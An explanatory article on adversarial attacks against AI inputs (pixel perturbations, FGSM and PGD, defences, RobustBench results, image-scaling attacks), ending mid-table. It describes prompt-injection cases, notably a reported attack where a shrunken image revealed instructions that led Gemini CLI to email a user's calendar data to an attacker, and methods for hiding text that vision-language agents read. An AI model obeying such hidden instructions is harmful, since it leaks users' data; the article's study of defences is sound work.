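# How attackers manipulate the inputs of AI systems, from image classifiers to voice assistants and robots

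## How AI systems take in, process and act on input

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data, such as a photograph, a spoken sentence or a web page, runs it through a trained model, and responds with a label, an answer or a movement. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in a large set of examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker can cause a wrong response by changing the input, without breaking into the program, even when the software runs exactly as its makers intended.

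The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known work to 1988. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute a change to an input that would alter a neural network's answer.

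### Three systems, step by step

The input pipeline runs from a physical signal through a sensor, conversion to digital data, preprocessing, and the model to the action that follows from the model's output. During preprocessing, the system automatically changes the input before the model receives it, for example by resizing an image or resampling sound.

An image classifier sorts photographs by what they show. In the camera, light passes through a lens and a mosaic of tiny colour filters onto an array of light-sensitive elements. A circuit reads the array, in many cameras one line at a time, and turns each measurement into a number. Since most elements sit behind a filter of a single colour, an image processor has to estimate the missing colours. It also removes noise, corrects tones and often crops, shrinks or compresses the picture. The classifier then computes a score for each label on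 a fixed list and picks the label with the highest score. The surrounding software determines how that label is used. For example, a photo album might file the picture under "dogs", while a moderation filter might block it.

The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 papers on the cameras of self-driving cars and describes attacks at every stage of this chain. Some attackers put printed pictures or stickers in front of the camera. Others blinded the sensor with strong light, disturbed movable lenses with sound, or used controlled light to put stripes across the images of cameras that read line by line. One team injected false image data into the connection between camera and computer. At later stages, attackers hid content that appeared only after the system had scaled the picture, or altered the pixels of the finished image. Only five of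 the 42 papers dealt with preparing the image, although every camera system has that stage. Kühr and colleagues judged that attacks on the later stages generally do more damage but are often harder to carry out, particularly where the attacker has to get into the vehicle's computer first. Attackers don't face that obstacle with a photo classifier on a website where anyone can upload a file.

*Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence by which a voice assistant processes sound. Sound waves vibrate a movable plate in the microphone, producing an electrical signal that a converter samples and turns into binary numbers. Preprocessing keeps the frequencies that contain most speech, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, removes echoes, cuts the recording into short frames and computes a set of numbers, called acoustic features, for each frame. One model matches those features to speech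 sounds and another picks the most likely sequence of words, though newer systems do both in a single model. Another component works out what the user wants, and a service then acts on it, for example by setting an alarm, unlocking a door or speaking a reply.

An attacker can play back a recording of someone's voice, or alter a recording so that the speech model transcribes words that a listener does not hear. An attacker can also send false analogue signals that the microphone's circuits convert into legitimate-looking digital speech. *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (2018) lists this attack, and *DolphinAttack* (2017) carried it out with ultrasound.

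A delivery robot goes through the loop many times a second, and each movement changes what its sensors pick up next. Serve Robotics, which runs such robots on city pavements, says their sensors include cameras, satellite positioning and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (2025) describes a design in which software estimates the robot's position from LiDAR scans, builds a grid map of free and occupied space, and plans a path across it, while a separate controller drives the motors at fixed intervals. Many robots also combine data from several sensors into one estimate of their surroundings, which is called sensor fusion. The research robot in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) carries a stereo camera, satellite positioning, LiDAR and a motion sensor.

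Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small robot cars that steer by one camera, a simpler design that makes the points of attack easy to locate. The camera delivers 30 frames a second. The software keeps the lower half of each frame, where the road is, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a neural network, which outputs the two coordinates of the point to steer towards. A controller converts these into steering and speed, and the whole process must finish within a tenth of a second to keep the car stable. The team projected false lane lines onto the floor, corrupted or replaced frames on their way from the camera, and changed pixels just before they reached the network. They also delayed frames and overrode the steering command after the network had finished, though overriding the command bypasses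 the input and is ordinary computer intrusion.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, see a particular danger in systems where the output of perception feeds straight into planning and control with little or no human oversight. An error at the camera can then spread to those later stages, though whether it does in a given system has to be measured.

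### Inputs an attacker can tamper with

Across all three systems, the material open to tampering falls into five kinds.

| Kind of input | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file | After the sensor, before preprocessing | A photo that shows something else once the system has shrunk it |
| Physical object | In front of the sensor | A stop sign with stickers on it |
| Energy aimed at a sensor | At the sensor and its circuits | A voice command in ultrasound, which people cannot hear |
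| Replaced data feed | Between the sensor and preprocessing | A recorded video in place of the live camera in an identity check |
| Text the system reads | Alongside the user's own request | A calendar invitation that contains instructions for the assistant |

Attackers who use files or physical objects usually add a perturbation, a change to an otherwise ordinary input. If the change makes a trained model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output, the altered input is called an adversarial example. Physical attacks are harder to build because a sticker has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, whereas a file reaches the system exactly as the attacker made it.

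Signal injection uses sound, light or radio energy to make a sensor register something that did not happen. It exploits the physics of the sensor, so a better model may not help. Attackers can also bypass the sensor by replacing its feed. Text attacks differ because the attacker need not distort the input. The system reads the words correctly, and the harm comes from following the instructions in them.

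### From fixed outputs to open instructions

Whatever an attacker does to the image, the network in the robot cars can only output a point in the picture, and a photo classifier can only return a label from its list. Attackers of such narrow systems can only choose among the outputs the designers provided, and the harm depends on what the surrounding software does with a wrong output.

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can produce almost any text, including commands to other programs. The designers' written instructions for steering the model are in the same stream of text as the user's request and any documents or web pages the system has fetched. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker insert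 database commands into a field meant for data.

In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model is meant to treat as data, so that the model follows them. The injection is indirect when a third party, not the user, supplies the material, and the user is then often the victim. Images and sound can also contain instructions. A vision-language model takes images and text together and produces text, and an audio-language model takes sound directly as input.

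Attacks can do still more harm when they target agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools such as a browser or an email account. After each call, the program carries out the action the model selected and adds the result to the model's next input. One hostile web page can therefore influence every later step, and the attacker could do anything the tools permit. Developers train models to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources, and they filter incoming text, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current measure protects fully against all known techniques. They advise designers to assume that injection can succeed whenever a model processes untrusted material.

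Robots are also starting to use foundation models, which are large models with broad general training. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, Serve is adding them to the navigation software that its delivery robots already use.

### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

A claim that an attack works is hard to judge without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

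Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what they violate. An attack on availability stops others from using the system, one on integrity makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, and one on privacy extracts information. For generative systems they add misuse, which means getting around the developer's limits on a model's output. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

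Attackers differ in their access to a system. Some can alter the input itself, while others can only send queries and observe the replies. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds "resource control", the ability to edit a document or web page that the model will later take in. An attacker needs only this ability to carry out indirect prompt injection.

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker can only observe its outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box attacks are more practical. A black-box attacker can still use white-box methods by preparing the attack on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and then trying it on the real target. When the attack also works on the target, this is called transfer.

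In this scheme, an evasion attack alters an input to a trained predictive model, such as a classifier, to change the model's output. Prompt injection is the corresponding category for generative models. Poisoning training data is a different kind of attack because it corrupts the model before it is deployed.

Published threat models vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software and knows the network completely. For voice assistants, Xu and colleagues assume that the device and its communications are secure, though the attacker may own the same model of device to practise on. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that nearly every attack it covered required no prior knowledge of the vehicle's system, yet Kühr and colleagues classed seven of the 14 physical-world attacks in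 their survey as white-box. The two surveys drew on different sets of papers, so neither shows how much a typical attacker has to know.

Real attackers may not use the mathematics at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

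Defences also need a threat model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and many published defences seemed effective until someone tested them against an adaptive attack.

### Where an attack success rate comes from

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. Its meaning depends on which result is counted, which can be a missed detection, a wrong transcription, a click or a completed bank transfer.

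In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested printed stop signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide them from object detectors. The most effective pattern made the detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases. The team then used the measured detection rates in a simulation of a whole driving system, including tracking, planning and braking, at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The car never ran the stop sign, because at the distances where it had to start braking, the detector still picked up the sign often enough for the software to keep tracking it. When the team redesigned the attacks to take account of the whole car's behaviour, violations rose by around 70%, so the first result applied only to the earlier attacks and did not show that the car was safe.

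Until recently, few studies of AI security in autonomous driving tested the whole system. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that 74.6% of the papers it reviewed had tested only the AI component. In research on speech and speaker recognition, by contrast, 94% of attack papers had evaluated the whole system.

The stage at which success is measured matters just as much for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used nine simulated websites to measure separately whether the agent clicked on the attacker's bait and whether the unauthorised change was in place when the agent stopped. Only the second counted as success. Attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time when the attacker learned from earlier attempts and 15.2% when it did not. Counting clicks would also have included agents that clicked and then did nothing the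 attacker wanted.

Counting successful attacks at an early stage, such as transcription, can also give too low a number. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), the assistant transcribed a meaningless sound as "switch on the light" instead of the target command, "turn on light", but still performed the action. A researcher who required an exact transcription would have recorded a failure.

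Two success rates may not be comparable even when they are measured at the same stage. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers on attacks against image classifiers report success at a fixed perturbation size, while others report the median size that an attack needed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once researchers fix the criteria for success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack. It also matters whether the attacker gets one try or can keep the best of many. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a comparison that would be invalid however many patients took part.

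## Small pixel changes that alter an image classifier's answer

An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An attacker who can edit those numbers can combine small changes in an enormous number of ways. For an ordinary neural network, at least one of those combinations will nearly always change the label while the picture looks the same to a person.

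Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for such combinations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a photograph and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change across 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried.

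Random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier than changes computed for that purpose. A network still classified handwritten digits correctly 51% of the time when noise had made them hardly readable. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large made it misclassify the digits every time.

### The panda image

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers moved every input value up or down by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not simply a faint image of a gibbon.

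The figure of 0.007 matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts the file to its own number scale. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the team changed the 32-bit numbers going into the network, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit picture they published. A copy of that picture therefore shows the panda without the change. An attacker who has to upload a normal image file needs a change that survives rounding to whole brightness steps.

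### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues could calculate the change in one step, without a long search. The loss function used in training, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network is, given its parameters θ, the input image x and the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to increase it.

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each input value, how steeply the loss rises when that value rises. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

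L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL

The last term multiplies each input's change by its slope and adds up the products. Suppose the attacker may move each input by at most ε. Each product is then largest when the input moves the full distance ε in the direction of its slope: up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, which gives

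δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It increases the loss for the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one, so the attacker did not choose "gibbon" in the panda example. An attacker who wants a particular label can instead reduce the loss for that label. Computing the gradient takes little work because backpropagation, the procedure used in training, already produces gradients of this kind. With a larger ε than in the panda image, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

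A white-box attacker can compute the gradient directly. Black-box attackers who do not rely on transfer can estimate it from the confidence scores that a model returns. If they see only labels, they can follow the boundary between two labels instead. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.01. Changing one input shifts the score by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But if the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative weight, the 1,000 shifts add up and raise the score by 1.0.

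If a coin flip decides each direction instead, most of the shifts cancel. The typical result is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, so the aligned change is more than 30 times as effective although no input has moved any further. The gap widens with the number of inputs:

| Number of inputs | Shift when the changes align | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
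| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 150.5 | 0.4 |

The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. A classifier can therefore handle noisy pictures well and still fail on a change much fainter than the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which FGSM gives the exact worst case. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of this size, but the digits remain readable.

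This arithmetic is simplified. Whether a shift of 1.0 changes the label depends on how far the score was from the threshold. Models with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so the last row of the table exaggerates the effect. Most importantly, a deep network isn't linear, so its slope at the original image describes its behaviour only nearby. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the argument to apply, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and are easy to train. They also pointed out that a large enough deep network could represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

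### Repeating the step

Since the slope changes as the image changes, a single large step can miss the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attack changes the image to increase the loss.

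In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared FGSM and PGD on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

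### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy is to show the network adversarial examples, with the correct labels, while it is learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example moving each colour value by at most ε, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the network's loss, and in the outer part the developer looks for parameters that keep that loss small. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the network on the altered versions. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the method doesn't guarantee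 this.

A network also needs enough capacity to resist attacks. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even when they could learn to classify images through ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.2% to 87.3% for a larger CIFAR-10 network.

Training with FGSM instead of PGD takes less computation but can produce a network that only seems resistant. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that training with FGSM examples cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same one-step method. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps kept 84.89% accuracy on ordinary images but had 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With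 changes half that size, it kept 61.58% under attack, so FGSM training can work for small changes and fail for larger ones.

### Defences that failed under adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's confidence scores, appeared to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

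Some defences work by making the gradient useless to an attacker. If a network rounds its input or transforms it at random, the calculated gradient may be zero, undefined or too noisy to follow. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described this effect. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. One of its techniques runs the image through the defence as normal but replaces the defence with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the seven defences' accuracy under attack: six had between 0% and 9%, and the seventh had 55% on handwritten digits. For several of them, the figures are for the new technique alone, without the adversarial training that its inventors had proposed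 to combine with it.

Detecting adversarial examples and refusing to process them has not proved easier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Goodfellow notes that even if a detector worked, a spammer could still gain something from inputs the system declines to classify.

By 2020, researchers knew that they had to test their proposed defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had done so. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion may not last. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack published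 defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as student exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, where a stronger model broke 21%. AI agents have become much better at programming since those results were published in March 2025.

### RobustBench and the cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers in a uniform way. Its main track uses CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. It runs AutoAttack on each model and also records any stronger result that other researchers obtain. In April 2026 the figures included these:

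| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, top-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), top-ranked model | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Classifiers have become more robust since 2017, but even the best CIFAR-10 model gets more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack. It needed 300 million synthetic training images to reach that accuracy.

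RobustBench partly disagrees with Tramèr and colleagues, arguing that a standard test can mostly measure resistance accurately if the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it admits. The leaderboard's records give both sides some support. For most entries, the lowest known accuracy under attack is the AutoAttack figure or within a fraction of a percentage point of it. But an attack adapted to the second-ranked model cut its accuracy from 75.28%, which would have put it first, to 73.10%. Another unusual design fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences near the bottom of the table have less than 2% accuracy under attack.

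The table probably understates how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is made resistant to attack. The best model appears to lose only about one point, but the standard model it is compared with is a smaller, older network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the defended models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture, and 12.01 points less accurate than the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet the gaps were 8.52 and 17.88 points, although the attacker there could change each value by only half as much. About half of the architecture matches are approximate, but restricting the CIFAR-10 comparison to exact matches hardly changes the result.

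Perfect accuracy under attack is probably the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top-ranked model, showed three people the attacked images that the model had misclassified. They recognised markedly fewer of these than of the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have recognised all the other images, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. Three people is a very small sample, but changes of 8 steps to an image of 32 by 32 pixels can evidently confuse people too.

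### Randomized smoothing

Tests of an adversarially trained classifier can only show that known attacks fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a proof for each image instead. The method adds different random noise to many copies of the image, has an ordinary classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label.

An attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so a small shift can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label has a large enough lead, no shift below a certain size can overturn it. That size is the radius

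R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the winning label, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and votes split 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. If the split is 99% to 1%, it grows to 1.16. The radius measures total change: square the change in every colour value, add up the squares and take the root.

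The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. It also can't be improved without more information about the classifier, because any change larger than R would fool some classifier with the same vote shares. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images within a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 3.0, they could certify only 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. These radii are small. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by a single brightness step would be invisible, but it adds up to about 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1.0. The true vote shares are also unknown, so the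 program estimates them from many noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines practical resistance, proof and the ability to scale across the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

### Attackers who make larger changes

All these measurements cover attacks that change the pixels only slightly, but real attackers rarely have to stay within that limit. The phishing pages described earlier are one example, and Vassilev and colleagues also report people using masks and wigs to get past an identity check. Such changes fall far outside the range that RobustBench tests, and a classifier that resists one kind of change often does not resist another.

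Researchers keep the limit on pixel changes because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so they can test a model on thousands of altered images without asking anyone what each one now shows. Mądry and colleagues treated the limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and called for better measures. A poor test result is still evidence that a service accepting uploaded files is vulnerable, since an attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones. A good result is much weaker evidence that the service is safe. For instance, a phishing filter could lose several percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images to adversarial training and still be vulnerable to cropping and blurring.

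## Images whose content changes when a system shrinks them

Phones take photographs several thousand pixels wide, but many image models accept only a few hundred, so the system shrinks the picture first. The user sees the original, while the model receives the small copy. If an attacker can make the small copy show something different from the original, even a model that resists every small pixel change will respond to the wrong picture.

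In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* how an attacker could use image shrinking to steal a user's Google Calendar data through Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that programmers run from the command line. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. When the system shrank it, written instructions became readable, and the model followed them, as language models often do with instructions they find in data. It used Zapier, a service that connects AI systems to other apps, to send the calendar data to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not show the shrunken picture, so the user could not see the instructions.

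The theft was possible because Trail of Bits had connected Zapier with its default configuration, which lets Gemini CLI carry out every Zapier action without asking the user. According to an automated news summary by AllMind AI, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its product's default configuration, because a user first has to switch off a safeguard. Both accounts can be true, because Zapier's default configuration switched off a safeguard in Gemini CLI.

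Trail of Bits also carried out image-scaling attacks on these products:

- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product

Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice by displaying the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one. Trail of Bits showed that the attack can work on these products but did not report how often it succeeds.

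### Aliasing

Suppose a program shrinks a 4×4 block of pixels to a single pixel. Fifteen pixels have a brightness of 200, which is light grey, and one has a brightness of 0, which is black. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel and discards the other fifteen. If it copies the black one, the result is 0, although the block looks light grey to a person. Averaging gives (15 × 200 + 0) / 16 = 187.5, which is only slightly darker than the light grey pixels.

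An attacker who knows which pixel the program copies from each block can hide a complete second picture by changing only those pixels, one sixteenth of the image. If the program averages each block instead, the attacker would have to blacken all sixteen pixels in a block to get a black pixel (0), and anyone could then see the hidden picture at full size.

Engineers call the underlying effect aliasing. A grid of samples can represent a repeating pattern correctly only if it has at least two samples per repeat. If the samples are further apart, fine detail turns into a coarser pattern that wasn't in the original, which is why a striped shirt can seem to shimmer on television. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker designs the fine detail so that shrinking the image produces a picture or sentence of their choice.

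Most scaling methods fall between copying and averaging. They compute each new pixel from a small window of old ones and give those near the centre more weight. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) shows that if such a method shrinks each side by a factor k and its window is w pixels wide, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most (w/k)².

| Method | Window width | Most pixels used, each side shrunk 4 times | Most pixels used, each side shrunk 8 times |
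|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Averaging | Grows with k | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can control how much a system shrinks an image by uploading a larger one. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid a shark in a 3,744-by-6,660-pixel photograph of a sloth. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, used only about 1.4% of those pixels when it shrank the photograph to 299 by 299 with its default bilinear method.

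Bicubic scaling can be vulnerable even when it uses every pixel, because it weights them so unevenly. In one example, Trail of Bits slightly brightened the most heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of a picture. Shrinking the picture turned the dark area red and made black lettering stand out against it.

### The two goals of the attack

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned this weakness into an automatic attack. The attacker starts with a source picture S, which people should see, and a smaller target picture T, which the model should receive. The altered image S + Δ has to meet two goals: it must look like S at full size, and it must shrink to something very close to T. Quiring and colleagues write the problem in this form, with τ here standing for a small tolerance:

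minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ

The attacker looks for the smallest total change to the original image that brings every pixel of the shrunken image within a tolerance τ of the target. Every pixel must also stay within its valid range. Common libraries scale an image by multiplying it by two fixed tables of weights, one vertical and one horizontal, so a standard optimization routine can solve the problem column by column and row by row.

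This formula does not include the classifier, whereas FGSM and PGD need the classifier's gradient or an estimate of it. Adversarial training therefore offers no protection, since a classifier that labels the small copy "wolf" is correct if that copy shows a wolf.

To test commercial services, Xiao and colleagues hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The image services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them "sheep" or "goat" with the highest confidence, while Microsoft Azure's results were less clear. The team did not know how the services shrank images, but most systems use one of a few methods and one of about a hundred sizes, so 150 test images were enough to find the right combination within minutes.

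Whether people overlook the hidden picture depends heavily on the software that shrinks the image. Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 people and asked what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, whose windows had a fixed width, most attacks went unnoticed once each side shrank by more than a factor of five. With the Pillow library's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted the hidden picture. Pillow widens its window as the image shrinks, so the attacker has to change far more pixels.

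### When smoothing works

Averaging is one form of anti-aliasing, which blends neighbouring pixels so that the result doesn't depend on only a few of them. Lohn tested anti-aliasing on 1,000 photographs, each with another photograph hidden inside it. With TensorFlow's default settings, the classifier Inception V3 identified the hidden picture correctly in 86.6% of cases, about the same as its accuracy on ordinary pictures. With anti-aliasing switched on, the figure fell to 0.3%. Anti-aliasing also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points, probably because it blurred them slightly. Lohn concluded that the defence had little downside while "completely eliminating the threat, at least as posed in the current work".

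Quiring and colleagues supported this with adaptive attacks, which tried to defeat averaging either by changing every pixel a little or by changing a few pixels completely. Both attacks always produced the target picture after shrinking, but they also always left parts of it visible at full size. Choosing a source picture that already resembled the target did not help enough to hide those parts.

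The team also designed a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaling method. Before scaling, it replaces each pixel the method will use with the median of the surrounding pixels. The filter blocked every existing attack, and the classifier gave the original picture's label in at least 99.6% of cases. An attacker who knew about the filter had to alter the picture so heavily that people nearly always noticed.

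Few defences against adversarial examples have withstood testing this well. Scaling is a short, fixed calculation, so researchers can work out exactly which pixels affect the result, which they cannot do for a deep network. But all these tests covered attacks that hide a picture in scattered pixels.

### Hidden text that survives smoothing

Six years later, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues instead hid text in the broad light and dark areas of an image. They used the shapes of the letters to guide an image generator as it drew scenes full of fine texture, such as woven fabric, dense leaves or reptile scales. At full size, the texture breaks up the letters. Shrinking the image blurs away the texture but leaves the letters visible, so smoothing helps the attacker here.

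The team made 300 test images of 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them with Lanczos scaling, a smooth method. They then asked four commercial vision-language models to describe each image and report any text in it. An attack counted as a success only if the model reported the hidden instruction in the small copy but not at full size. At 64 by 64 pixels, the success rate averaged 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o in between. The team had trained the generator with feedback from a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-VL, and fixed the images before testing the four targets, so the attack transferred to all of them. An existing generator for hiding patterns in scenes reached 41.08%.

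The criterion compares a model's answers at two image sizes. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people would overlook the words at full size, so 58.75% does not measure how often the images would deceive users.

Lohn's claim therefore holds only for the attack he tested. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the hidden text with averaging, a median filter, a blur and JPEG compression. These methods remove fine detail, but the text was written in coarse shapes, so the attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with each of them, compared with 68% without any defence.

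Size limits this attack much more than smoothing does:

| Size of the small copy | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
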